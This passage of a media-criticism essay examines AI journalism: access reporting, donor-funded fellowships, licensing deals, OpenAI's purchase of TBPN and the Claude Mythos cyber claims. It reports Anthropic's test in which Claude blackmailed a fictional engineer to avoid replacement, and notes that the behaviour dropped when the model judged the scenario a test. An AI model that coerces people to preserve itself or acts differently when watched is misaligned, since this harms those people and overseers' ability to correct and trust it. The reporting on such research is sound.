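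Hao had access and still wrote the harshest of the profiles, so reporters whom a lab lets in don't always flatter it. *'It's not progress, and we can stop it'* (Cadwalladr, 2026), a May interview with Hao, describes her as alarmed by what she found inside and encouraged by a growing coalition against the power of the technology companies. Her later views don't show that she was hostile when she arrived.

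A fair account doesn't guarantee further access either. Levy says that after his book about Facebook, the company told him he had done a fair job and that nobody would ever get such access again.

### The blackmail test

Reporters didn't need to visit Anthropic to get the most widely repeated story to come out of the company in 2025, because Anthropic published it. In May it released the model Claude Opus 4 with a system card, a long document in which a lab reports its tests of a new model. In one test, researchers asked Claude to act as an assistant at a fictional company and to consider how its actions would affect its goals in the long run. They gave it emails implying that an engineer would soon replace it with another AI system and that this engineer was having an affair. Claude often threatened to reveal the affair, doing so in 84% of runs even when the emails described the replacement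 as a more capable model that shared its values.

Anthropic was frank in the system card about how artificial the test was. Claude strongly preferred to argue for its survival by ethical means, such as emailing pleas to the people in charge. To draw out the blackmail, the researchers designed a scenario in which those means would not help, and Claude could only blackmail the engineer or accept its replacement.

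The 84% is therefore a rate within one scenario, and the public risk also depends on how often similar scenarios occur. If, for example, one AI assistant in ten million ever faced such a scenario, the same rate would mean one case of blackmail for about every 12 million assistants. Nobody knows the real frequency, and it could rise as companies give AI programs more access to email and more power to act. The test still shows that the ordinary training of a leading model had not ruled out such behaviour.

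Headlines differed in whether they made clear that the scenario was simulated. Semafor's *Anthropic's AI resorts to blackmail in simulations* (2025) did so, and its first sentences explained that both the company and the emails were fictional. Fortune's headline the same day was *Anthropic's new AI model threatened to reveal engineer's affair to avoid being shut down* (Nolan, 2025). Someone who saw only that would think that a real engineer had a real affair, though the summary below it did include the words "fictional test".

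A month later Anthropic published a follow-up study of 16 models from several companies. Fortune's headline for Nolan (2025), *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, tied the figure to situations in which the models' goals or existence were threatened. Again, the headline didn't mention that the scenarios were fictional, but the photo caption did. "Up to" was accurate, since Claude Opus 4 and one of Google's models reached 96%, while models from OpenAI, xAI and DeepSeek reached around 80%. Anthropic also wrote that it had seen no sign of such behaviour in real use. That is probably the most useful fact for a worried reader, though it is the least likely to make a headline.

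Between those two stories, Fortune also ran a commentary by Sharon Goldman on how to report such tests. *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know* (Goldman, 2025) also calls in its headline for the public to "understand what it means". Labs deserve criticism for hiding bad results, but a lab that publishes one risks a headline like Fortune's, and other labs may publish less as a result.

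Cooper's CBS report in November used the version of the test from the follow-up study, in which Claude ran an email account at a firm called SummitBridge and threatened an employee called Kyle. CBS told viewers that the company and Kyle were fictional, and that this was an "extreme stress test" meant to leave Claude with "few options". This described the test better than many newspaper headlines had. But CBS did not report that Claude tended to use honest means when it had them, or what the researchers had told Claude about goals. It did describe the threat in detail, including the five-minute deadline.

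In explaining the behaviour, CBS stated that Claude "has no thoughts or feelings", then a sentence or two later reported that Anthropic's researchers had found patterns of activity inside it that they identified as panic. Both statements can be true. Joshua Batson's team looks for patterns in the model's internal workings that go along with particular situations or words, and "panic" is the team's name for one of them. It need not mean that anything inside the model is frightened. CBS didn't explain this to its audience, though an independent specialist could have done so in a sentence.

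CBS also reported that Anthropic had made changes, and that Claude no longer attempted blackmail when the company repeated the test. This is good news, but not conclusive. In the follow-up study, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in about 55% of the runs in which it stated that the situation seemed real, and in about 6.5% of those in which it stated that this was a test. The later result may mean that Anthropic had fixed the underlying tendency, or that a newer model recognised a scenario that had been widely reported. Anthropic published the code for the study, so outsiders could repeat the original experiment, which supports Amodei's point that people can verify some things now.

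Sceptics have a decent reason to see the blackmail story as marketing. Amodei has written that Anthropic deliberately publicises its more worrying findings, and he gives this one as an example. A story about a machine fighting to survive makes the machine sound formidable. But the finding also reflected badly on the product Anthropic was launching that day, and the company published the details that make it less dramatic. Most of the exaggeration came later, as editors shortened the story. Even a careful headline can sound dramatic. CBS titled a second report *Why Anthropic's AI Claude tried to contact the FBI in a test*, though it was about an experiment in which Claude runs the office vending machines.

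### Levy's defence of access

Levy told CJR that he doesn't go into a company like Anthropic to trash it, and that if it lets him in, he owes it a fair hearing and the chance to tell its story. He also talks to outsiders and critics. He thinks such a story should record who the people at the company are and how they work. Critics can then point to what the executives told him.

Levy's interviewer raised an objection that many journalists make, that any coverage of an AI company promotes the company's narrative unless it criticises the company or exposes wrongdoing. Levy answered that he doesn't think AI is overhyped, and that he doesn't need a press officer to tell him language models are a big deal, because anyone can see it by using them.

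The objection is too broad as stated, because it would apply to any accurate description of a company that was behaving well. A comment on *The Case for Journalism on AI* offers a better test. The commenter would welcome an article that argued hard for either extreme, but objects to writers who give no reasons and either rewrite press releases or express a distaste for Silicon Valley. Roose's article passes that test, since he set out Liang's argument, gave Amodei's replies and explained which of them he found weak. CBS's written report mostly does not, because it mentions the charge against Amodei without the reasoning behind it.

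Levy's claim that critics can use his details also holds up. His remark about what excites OpenAI's researchers is useful to a critic because nobody can dismiss it as an enemy's work. He gave CJR another example, from Anthropic, that a reporter on the phone would have missed. He hadn't expected Claude to become a theme of his profile, but the staff kept bringing it up in meetings, almost as if it were another employee.

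That example also shows the limit of his defence. Levy's rule is that what he finds inside a place is always more interesting than what he expected. But what he finds depends on which meetings he attends, and he is unlikely to be invited to meetings with the lawyers.

### What OpenAI's profiles had missed

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, and that the agreement forbade them to mention that it existed. Those who refused, or who signed and broke the terms, could lose the stake in the company they had already earned, which made up much of their pay. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left because he doubted that OpenAI would act responsibly as it approached AGI, told Vox that he had given up a large sum by not signing.

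Altman wrote the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned stake, that the provision should never have been in the documents, and that he had not known about it and was embarrassed. Vox then obtained company papers bearing his signature that gave OpenAI broad powers to take back stakes. Within a week of the first report, OpenAI had told former employees that it would not cancel their stakes and had released most of them from the promise not to criticise it. *The Case for Journalism on AI* cites this as proof that investigations can force a company to change. Few stories about AI have had such a quick and visible effect.

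The agreements also raise doubts about whether earlier stories were balanced. Careful reporters who visit a company usually call former employees to hear the other side. Some former OpenAI employees had promised not to criticise the company and could not disclose that promise, which would have affected even sceptical reporters. The agreements fit Hao's 2020 description of a company preoccupied with secrecy and loyalty, although the documents Vox published don't show what her sources had signed.

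OpenAI had other secrets that month. The company had promised in July 2023 to spend 20% of its computing power on controlling AI far more capable than people. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reported in Fortune, citing unnamed sources, that the team responsible never received it. The promise was public when Levy's profile came out two months after OpenAI made it, but only employees could know whether the company kept it, and they talked only after a dispute. Fortune (2024) described the departures around that time of Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had helped lead the attempt to fire Altman; Jan Leike, who said as he left that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products"; and Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher, who suggested that the company was dividing the people who raised concerns.

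Outsiders learn about different things than visitors do, but they have their own blind spots, so they aren't necessarily better reporters. In CJR's *One Company, One Beat*, four reporters each describe covering one large company, mostly without its help. Caroline O'Donovan, who covered Amazon for The Washington Post, looked for groups of employees with specific grievances, because hardly anyone else there would talk. This is a good way to find problems, but it overrepresents unhappy people, as an official tour overrepresents contented ones. Edward Niedermeyer, who has written about Tesla since 2008, concluded that the company regarded its dealings with him as all-out war, and says he is not trying to conform to "a certain ideal of journalism". Readers should allow for that, as they should for Levy's friendly history with the people he profiles.

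Two of the four combine the methods. Mark Gurman, who covers Apple for Bloomberg, thinks a good reporter should be able to work with a company and also get stories when it refuses to cooperate. Brooks Barnes, who covers Disney for The New York Times, never asks permission. He tells Disney he is writing a story, offers to hear its side, and makes clear that he will publish either way. This removes much of a company's leverage, but it can't get him into meetings.

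The New Yorker used both approaches in 2026, on different companies. While Lewis-Kraus spent months inside Anthropic, the magazine also investigated Altman and OpenAI. According to Tech Brew, a business newsletter, the magazine's writers drew on secret memos compiled by Sutskever and more than 200 pages of notes Amodei kept while working at OpenAI. They alleged that Altman had repeatedly neglected the safety commitments he championed in public. According to a passage shared on Readwise, a service for saving extracts, OpenAI's founders had built it as a nonprofit whose board was to put humanity's safety before the company's survival.

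Notes from the time are better evidence than memories, and OpenAI had no chance to edit them for a visiting reporter. But the men who wrote them are hardly neutral. Sutskever had tried to remove Altman and now runs a lab of his own. Amodei runs OpenAI's closest rival, which has built its brand on keeping safety promises and benefits from a story about Altman breaking his. The New Yorker's writers depended on what people with a stake in the story had decided to write down, much as a reporter on an official tour depends on what the company decides to show.

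## Who pays for coverage: fellowships, licensing deals and TBPN

Both sides of the dispute over AI risk fund news coverage. This funding can influence who covers AI, whereas a lab that gives a reporter access can influence a single story. Donors who worry about extinction pay the salaries of reporters in well-known newsrooms. AI companies pay publishers to license their articles, and in April 2026 OpenAI bought the talk show TBPN.

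### Fellows in the newsroom

Cillian Crosson founded the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism in 2022. Its main programme is a one-year fellowship. Reporters take a ten-week course on AI and journalism, then spend nine months at an outlet such as Bloomberg, The Guardian or Time. Tarbell pays the fellows, so the outlet gets a reporter for free. *Tarbell program for AI reporting seeks applicants* (Roush, 2026) lists a stipend of $60,000 to $80,000, or up to $110,000 for people with at least five years' experience.

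The programme grew from seven fellows in 2024 to 16 in 2025. If the estimate of about 20 full-time AI reporters worldwide was even roughly right, the 2025 class was a large addition to the beat.

Tarbell's largest donor is Coefficient Giving, the foundation called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. The foundation also supplied most of the Center for AI Safety's money. It spends the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, who signed the 2023 statement on extinction. The Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, is a smaller donor to Tarbell.

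Tarbell promises on its website to choose applicants for "journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not ideological alignment". Its appeals to effective altruists emphasise AI risk and policy. A recruiting post, *Tarbell Fellowship 2024*, describes a community of journalists who can "focus the collective conversation on the most important risks from AI". A later one, *Applications for the 2026 Tarbell Fellowship are open*, adds that journalists can "drive engagement with specific policy proposals". On its Manifund fundraising page, *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, the center tells donors that newsrooms will probably fail to cover AI urgently enough, partly because many journalists doubt that it could pose society-wide risks.

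The appeals don't prove that the website's promise is false, because someone can want accurate reporting and also expect it to worry people. But "specific policy proposals" is campaigners' language, and an editor deciding whether to host a fellow should read the appeals as well as the website.

### The NBC dispute

In the autumn of 2025 NBC News published a story by its Tarbell fellow about OpenAI's legal tactics against nonprofits that had criticised it. OpenAI had subpoenaed several of them. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the campaign group Encode, said on X that a sheriff had served him with a subpoena at home. According to The Decoder, it demanded his communications with California lawmakers, students and former OpenAI employees about a state law on AI transparency that Encode had helped to draft. Calvin accused OpenAI of using its lawsuit with Elon Musk as a pretext to intimidate critics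 and imply that Musk was behind them all.

Tani (2025) reported for Semafor, in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, that OpenAI complained privately to NBC about who had paid for a story, not about the reporting. Tarbell paid the writer, and the Future of Life Institute, one of the groups in the story, helped fund Tarbell. NBC then quietly added a note disclosing the connection.

Crosson answered that Tarbell keeps "a strict firewall" between its funding and what fellows write, and never directs coverage, assignments or angles. People familiar with the arrangements at NBC, Bloomberg and The Verge's parent company told Tani that fellows work under the newsrooms' own editors. Crosson thought it telling that OpenAI had tried to discredit the reporting instead of addressing its findings.

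He was right about the findings. The San Francisco Standard also reported the subpoenas, and Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gets Conspiracy-Brained, Subpoenas Nonprofits* drew on its account, so the story doesn't depend on NBC's fellow. But OpenAI was right about the disclosure. The story was about a fight between OpenAI and its critics, and readers should know that one of those critics helps to fund the organisation that pays the reporter, which NBC could have told them on the first day.

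The institute's money may not have gone to the fellow. Future of Life Institute's *Tarbell* (2025) records a $150,000 grant for a separate programme, which pays established journalists for particular projects. This weakens the link only somewhat, because funding for one programme leaves an organisation with more to spend on the others.

### What the donors got

Critics suspect that fellows write what the donors want to read. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* reviewed the 2025 fellows' articles and found that AI safety and regulation were among the most frequent topics. Its examples include articles on chatbots that may encourage self-harm or eating disorders, leaks of sensitive data, deepfakes, cheating, bigotry and data centres' energy use.

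Extinction isn't among them, and the closest is the tendency of some models to pursue their own goals while misleading users. Several of the others resemble the present-day harms that Timnit Gebru and her co-authors accused the pause letter of ignoring. If the donors wanted stories about the end of the world, they got few. They may be content with any story that suggests AI needs rules, but then the fellows are hard to distinguish from other reporters, because jobs, deception and privacy dominate negative coverage of AI in general. The Examiner didn't compare the fellows with anyone. A fair test would compare their articles with those of staff reporters on the same beat, at the same outlets and in the same months.

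The Examiner's argument about staffing is stronger. NBC News took on its fellow a month before announcing major layoffs. A firewall can stop donors from choosing the story, but the donors still gave NBC an extra AI reporter while it was cutting other jobs. That could influence coverage even if every fellow reported fairly.

The best argument for the arrangement is that the fellows seem to be good at the work. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher whom several of them had interviewed, wrote on the Manifund page that they had read the papers, asked critical questions and made far fewer factual errors than the average journalist he dealt with. He was recommending a $10,000 donation and works in the field the donors support, so he is hardly neutral, but his claim is specific enough for other researchers to check against their own experience. Tani also credits the fellows with real scoops,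 some critical of both OpenAI and Anthropic.

Tani nevertheless thinks editors should hesitate to host reporters paid by a group with a point of view while trust in the media is at a record low. Semafor itself had briefly hosted a fellow but ended the agreement without publishing any of the fellow's work. A leading expert on ethics in nonprofit media declined to give Tani an opinion because of ties to one of the organisations involved.

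In September 2026, Tarbell returned $28,650 that it had raised through Manifund, because Manifund had decided to hire Caroline Ellison, who had pleaded guilty to fraud over the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. A donor's reputation can damage a newsroom even when the donor never interferes with its articles, so newsrooms that host fellows should disclose the funding without waiting for a complaint.

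### Payments for articles

AI companies want articles for two purposes. They train models on archives, and they let chatbots draw on current news to answer questions. FT Strategies, the Financial Times' consultancy, has compiled public announcements of deals, including these:

| AI company | Publications |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Associated Press, Financial Times, The Guardian, Le Monde, El País, Time, The Times, The Wall Street Journal, Politico, Die Welt, The Washington Post |
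| Meta | Reuters, CNN, Fox News, USA Today, Le Monde, Le Figaro, El País, Süddeutsche Zeitung |
| Perplexity (an AI search engine) | Time, Der Spiegel, USA Today, Le Monde, El País, The Independent |
| Microsoft | Associated Press, USA Today |
| Amazon | The New York Times |
| Google | Associated Press |

The announcements give few details about the deals. OpenAI's deal with The Washington Post covers content for search, and the Associated Press agreed to share "select news content and technology" with OpenAI. Perplexity offered publishers a share of its revenue. The form of payment affects a publisher's incentives, because a publisher with a share of revenue earns more as the chatbot grows, while one with a fixed fee mainly needs the buyer to renew.

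Jim VandeHei, the chief executive of Axios, sees his company's deal with OpenAI as an ordinary sale. "If that payment feels like it's a fair transaction price, you say yes," he told the Columbia Journalism Review in August 2026.

The Pulitzer Center's *The Complicated Relationship Between Journalism Funding and Tech* (2026) is warier. Google and Facebook once offered publishers special formats that promised more readers and revenue, and publishers ended up more dependent on the two companies. Now AI summaries answer people's questions without sending them to news sites. Many publishers accuse AI companies of training on their work without permission, and dozens of lawsuits are under way.

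Money may not always make coverage friendlier, since some publishers are suing AI companies. The New York Times sued OpenAI in 2023 and later licensed its work to Amazon. Publishers have a financial interest in the outcome of these lawsuits as well as in their next licensing contract, and readers deserve to know about both.

Some newsrooms receive payments from opposing sides. Time has deals with OpenAI and Perplexity and has hosted four Tarbell fellows. The Guardian has a deal with OpenAI and has hosted one Tarbell fellow. If each payment bought a slant, the payments would push these newsrooms' coverage in opposite directions.

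To show that the deals changed coverage, a researcher would need to know how the newspapers covered AI before. The Wall Street Journal already leaned towards AI's benefits before ChatGPT existed, so a friendly article there today is no evidence that its deal with OpenAI had an effect. The researcher would need to find that the gap in coverage between publishers with and without deals widened after the deals began.

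Single stories can at least show that a deal doesn't guarantee favorable coverage. When OpenAI bought TBPN, Axios' *OpenAI acquires tech talk show TBPN* (2026) said the purchase underscored an effort to "shape the public conversation on AI". But a deal could matter most when editors decide not to run a story, and published coverage doesn't show those decisions.

Ownership can influence coverage more directly than a licensing deal. The Washington Post has run unsigned editorials, podcasts and guest columns supporting the construction of more data centres. The Pulitzer Center cites reporting that these often didn't clearly disclose that the paper's owner, Jeff Bezos, is the largest shareholder of Amazon, one of the world's biggest data centre operators. Bezos has owned the Post since 2013, but its coverage still leaned towards AI's downsides in 2021 and 2022.

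### OpenAI buys a talk show

TBPN (Technology Business Programming Network) is a live talk show that runs for three hours every weekday. Its hosts, John Coogan and Jordi Hays, are former start-up founders who interview technology executives and bang a giant gong to celebrate good news such as a funding round. Sam Altman calls it his favourite tech show and invested in Coogan's first company, the meal-replacement brand Soylent, according to Michigan Public (2026).

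OpenAI announced on 2 April 2026 that it had bought TBPN. Neither side disclosed the price. *The AI Sector's Crass Bid for Media Domination* (Futrelle, 2026) repeats the Financial Times' figure of "low hundreds of millions" of dollars, while *Why Top Tech Titans Talk to TBPN* (Frankel, 2026) gives a reported $100 million to $125 million. The show has about 70,000 viewers a day, so even $100 million comes to roughly $1,400 per viewer. When Jeff Bezos bought the Washington Post, he paid about $550 for each copy it sold on a weekday. TBPN's small audience includes many founders, investors and executives, which probably explains the price.

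Fidji Simo, OpenAI's chief executive of applications, explained the purchase of TBPN in a message to staff, which the company published (OpenAI, 2026). She wrote that TBPN would choose its own guests and make its own editorial decisions, and that the agreement would protect this independence. The show would report to Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer. Simo also wanted to use the team's talent for communications and marketing outside the show.

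TBPN also agreed to close its advertising business. The Indian Express' *Sam Altman's OpenAI just bought popular talk show TBPN* reports that the business brought in $5 million in 2025 and was on track for $30 million in 2026. Without it, the hosts no longer have to please sponsors, but they depend on OpenAI.

OpenAI argued that media companies have long belonged to larger businesses, and gave ABC, CBS, NBC and Bloomberg News as examples. The comparison is fair on ownership, but journalists at those outlets don't normally help market the owner's products. TBPN's staff may have to decide how hard to question OpenAI in the same week they help promote it.

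The Decoder's *OpenAI decides the best way to fight critical AI coverage* asks why OpenAI would buy TBPN if it didn't want to influence coverage, when it could have sponsored the show instead. Lehane gave a partial answer in Semafor's *OpenAI's talk show acquisition points to the industry's image problem* (2026). He said that the more independent the show seems, the more effective it will be. That gives OpenAI a reason to keep its promise of independence, but only while independence is useful to it.

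OpenAI may also have given up little by making the promise. Futrelle quotes Patrick Redford of the website Defector, who wrote that the show was already so devoted to cheering for powerful people in tech "as to have been indistinguishable from marketing". Altman said he didn't expect the hosts to go any easier on OpenAI, but if Redford is right, they had little room to do so.

The purchase is also some evidence against the claim that frightening people helps to sell AI, because a company that thought bad news was good for business would have little reason to spend $100 million on upbeat coverage. Palazzolo reports in *Why OpenAI's Fidji Simo Bought the TBPN Podcast* that the purchase followed a series of public relations stumbles, and Semafor saw it as an attempt to improve a story about AI that had turned negative. But the bad news Futrelle lists is mostly about lawsuits from families who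 blame ChatGPT for relatives' suicides and about a contract with the Pentagon. OpenAI could want less of that news and still think that talk of world-changing power attracts investors.

Two months after the sale, the show was still on the air every weekday. Frankel reported 70,000 regular daily viewers, the same figure Futrelle had used in April. There is no sign of the growth that OpenAI hoped for or the loss of viewers that Semafor expected, though Frankel may have repeated an old number. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz launched its own publication, Future.com, in 2021, but it lasted less than a year and a half. TBPN has the advantage that it already had an audience before the sale.

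Audience figures can't show whether the hosts have become gentler. Someone would have to compare how they questioned executives at OpenAI and at its rivals before and after April 2026, and how much time they gave to OpenAI's failures, such as its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July.

### Who chooses, and what the audience learns

| Channel | Who chooses the reporter | Who chooses the story | What the audience is told |
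|---|---|---|---|
| Tarbell fellowship | Tarbell selects fellows and a newsroom agrees to host them | The newsroom's editors and the fellow | Tarbell names its donors, but NBC added a note to its story only after OpenAI complained |
| Licensing deal | The publisher | The publisher | The companies announce the deal, but a reader of one story may never have seen the announcement |
| TBPN | OpenAI bought a show with its hosts in place | The hosts, under the sale agreement | OpenAI announced the purchase and the promise of independence |

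Tarbell and OpenAI make similar promises that whoever pays will not interfere with the stories, and both may keep them. But neither needs to interfere to get coverage it likes, because Tarbell looks for people who are already thinking deeply about how AI could transform the world, and OpenAI bought TBPN, whose hosts were already friendly to the industry. Tarbell fellows also have editors outside Tarbell who can reject a story or demand another source, while TBPN's hosts now work for the company they cover.

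## Claude Mythos Preview in 2026: warning or sales pitch

On 7 April 2026, five days after OpenAI announced that it had bought TBPN, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to offer the model to the general public. It said the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws in software that defenders needed a head start. Critics called this marketing, as they had with earlier warnings. But outsiders could check this warning, because a model's skill at hacking is much easier to measure than the chance of human extinction.

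### What Anthropic announced

In its announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic claimed that AI models can now beat "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software flaws. In a few weeks its staff had used Mythos to find thousands of serious flaws that the software's developers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another had been in FFmpeg, which many programs use to handle video, for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

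Anthropic published a technical post the same day, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). The post described how engineers with no security training had set the model to work overnight and woken up to a complete, working attack. The previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned a set of known Firefox flaws into working attacks twice in several hundred tries. Mythos did so 181 times. Anthropic hadn't trained Mythos specifically to hack. The skill came with general improvements in coding and reasoning, so the company expected other developers to have it soon too.

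Anthropic limited access to Mythos so that the people who maintain important software could search that software for flaws before attackers had a similar model. A flaw is most dangerous after an attacker learns of it and before users install a fix. The company gave Mythos to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, and to more than 40 other organisations. It promised them up to $100 million in free use and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. It planned to test new safeguards on a less risky model, and hoped to offer models like Mythos widely once the safeguards worked.

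Anthropic could prove little of this on the day because more than 99% of the flaws had not yet been fixed, and describing them would have helped attackers. Carlini and colleagues admitted that this made some of their claims hard to verify. As a partial remedy, they published hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from a document. When Anthropic later publishes the document, anyone can recompute the fingerprint and confirm that the company already had that exact text in April. Until then, a hash doesn't show whether the flaw is real or serious.

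In the technical post, Carlini and colleagues also wrote that the FFmpeg flaw was not critical and would be hard to turn into a working attack. Anthropic left that out of the announcement, where the flaw was one of three showcase examples.

The presentation was elaborate, with a video and a 244-page system card. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic had never before published a system card for a model it wasn't selling. But once their free credits ran out, the few organisations chosen to use Mythos would pay $25 for every million tokens (fragments of words) the model read and $125 for every million it wrote. The same day, Amazon's cloud business listed it as "a fundamentally new model class" in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026).

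Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* called the day "mostly unsettling" and reported that a leading lab had built a model it considered too dangerous to release. As with GPT-2, the words "too dangerous" don't appear in the company's announcement, but they are a fair paraphrase. Some people who didn't work for a partner also took the warning seriously. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers*, the independent developer Simon Willison (2026) wrote that the restriction sounded necessary.

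### "Fear-based marketing"

On the journalist Ashlee Vance's podcast, Sam Altman accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing". Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026) reports that he compared it to telling people that you have built a bomb and are about to drop it on them, then adding, "we will sell you a bomb shelter for $100 million". He also suggested that some people in technology use safety as a reason to keep AI in the hands of a few, and said OpenAI would lean towards releasing its models more broadly.

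The $100 million figure is odd, since that was the value of the free use Anthropic was giving away. Altman also had an obvious interest, because OpenAI competes with Anthropic for business customers. OpenAI soon restricted a cyber tool of its own. Mark Zuckerberg, who also criticised talk of doom, was promoting Meta's open models, which anyone can download. Their interests don't make the charge wrong, but neither man is a neutral judge of whether a competitor should hold back its product.

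Journalists had less to gain. Thomas Germain's BBC essay placed Mythos in a line of industry warnings that went back to GPT-2. Parmy Olson's column, carried by The Straits Times, drew on research going back to the 1940s, which shows that people find an argument more persuasive when the speaker admits its weaknesses. That may explain why Altman would tell senators that AI could "go quite wrong", but it fits Mythos poorly. Saying that a model found a flaw everyone else had missed for 27 years is a boast as well as a warning, whereas admitting a weakness might put buyers off. Olson acknowledged that she could hardly judge how much of the warning was scaremongering without any insight into the model.

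Brian Phillips of The Ringer offered a simpler explanation, which Jim Naureckas of the media watchdog FAIR cited approvingly. Phillips argued that AI companies warn about the dangers of their products because they are selling a story about transformational power as well as a product. A Ford executive launching a pickup truck, by contrast, doesn't give speeches about how many more people it will kill. The announcement might make people wary of Anthropic, but it would also make Mythos seem very important. He thought such talk also keeps people from saying that AI products are full of bugs and not very useful.

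Naureckas describes Anthropic as saying its creation "could destroy the internet", and Phillips imagines a sales pitch about destroying humanity. Anthropic had claimed neither. It had warned of severe consequences for economies, public safety and national security if such abilities spread to careless or hostile people. Critics of AI warnings often exaggerate them before mocking them, which leaves readers less able to judge the original warnings.

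In June the computer scientist Cal Newport named the wider habit "doom trolling". His example was also a Ford pickup, one that the company warns may burst into flames. Newport, in *Dear AI Companies*, argues that labs have two possible positions, and both are bad:

- If they believe their products could cause widespread harm, they should stop at once and try to stop everyone else.
- If they don't believe it, they are "laundering the anxiety of millions" to enrich a few shareholders.

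Newport was attacking a different Anthropic publication, a report on AI systems that improve themselves beyond human control. His argument is weaker against Mythos, because the company held the product back from the public. The danger also differed, because a truck that catches fire is faulty, while Mythos worked as intended and found faults in other companies' software. Newport mocks the labs' usual defence, that someone less cautious would build the technology anyway, by having his imaginary Ford use it. Rejecting that defence gives a reason to condemn the labs but, like Brian Merchant's argument in 2023, doesn't show that their fear is fake. A reader commenting on Newport's post added that fossil fuel companies knew in the 1970s that their business was dangerous and hid it. A lab that announces a danger at least lets other people respond.

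The most useful criticism came from people who work in security. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a data-transfer tool built into a vast range of products, called the launch "an amazingly successful marketing stunt" in *Mythos Finds a Curl Vulnerability* (2026). The security writer Bruce Schneier called it "a fantastic PR move" in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, where he also complained that news outlets had "uncritically parroted" the company and objected that Anthropic was asking for trust while refusing to release details. CSO Online's *Behind the Mythos hype, Glasswing has just one confirmed CVE* (2026) quoted Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck as saying there was "very little concrete data". A CVE is an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws. Critics particularly wanted to know how often Mythos raised false alarms, because a tool that finds a thousand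 real flaws is much less impressive if it also reports ten thousand false ones.

### What the UK's testers found

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, had used Mythos and had nothing to sell. It published its results the same month in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

AISI first gave Mythos self-contained puzzles that require breaking into a test system and retrieving a hidden piece of text. Before April 2025, no model could complete the expert-level puzzles. Mythos succeeded on 73% of attempts. AISI then tested it on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model.

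The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended company systems once someone had given it network access. AISI could not say whether the model could attack well-defended ones. This is a serious ability, but it falls short of the claim that Mythos could break into anything.

In May, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos. It completed the same simulation in six of ten attempts and a second one, which the April version had failed, in three of ten. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* also reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed the first simulation in three of ten attempts, equalling Mythos's April result. Ten attempts are too few to rank the models, since two equally good ones would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time.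 The Decoder's headline, *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, was a reasonable summary.

So Anthropic had been right that others would soon catch up. Schneier was also right, at least by late spring, to doubt that Mythos was uniquely capable, although he went further, saying it was "just not true" that the model was better than others at finding flaws. AISI's simulations test a different skill, carrying out an attack, and Mythos had been clearly ahead of the other models AISI tested in April.

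AISI also tracks the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the tasks take human experts. In February it estimated that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos and GPT-5.5 both beat that trend, but AISI couldn't tell whether they marked a new one. Its test suite had only six tasks that take experts eight hours or more, and Mythos solved all of them every time.

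### Counting the bugs

Anthropic's own evidence improved in May, when its update *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the company and its roughly 50 partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws. Mozilla had found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in an earlier version. The internet company Cloudflare thought Mythos raised fewer false alarms than human testers. These reports have some value as evidence because the companies were examining their own code, though Anthropic chose the partners and which results to mention.

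The company had also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code is public and often maintained by volunteers. There Mythos estimated that 6,202 of the flaws it found were of high or critical severity. Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had assessed 1,752 of those and judged 90.6% to be real. That is a false-alarm rate of about 9%, which is low for automated reports. Severity was another matter, and different people checking different samples got very different answers:

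| When | What people checked | Who checked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 198 reports | Contractors hired by Anthropic | Agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% |
| May | 1,752 open-source findings rated high or critical | Mostly six outside security firms | 90.6% real, 62.4% high or critical |
| May | 5 findings in curl | curl's maintainers | 1 security flaw, 1 ordinary bug, 3 false alarms |
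| Nearly five months after launch | Published findings with two severity ratings | The software's maintainers | Maintainers rated 51.3% high or critical, and the model 91.5% |

The last row comes from *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), which reviews the public ledger where Anthropic records its reports. Maintainers know how people use their software, so they can see when a frightening flaw sits in code that no attacker can reach. They may also prefer not to call their own mistakes critical. Even so, the gap is large enough to suggest that "thousands" of critical and high-severity flaws was an overstatement for the open-source findings, at least by maintainers' standards.

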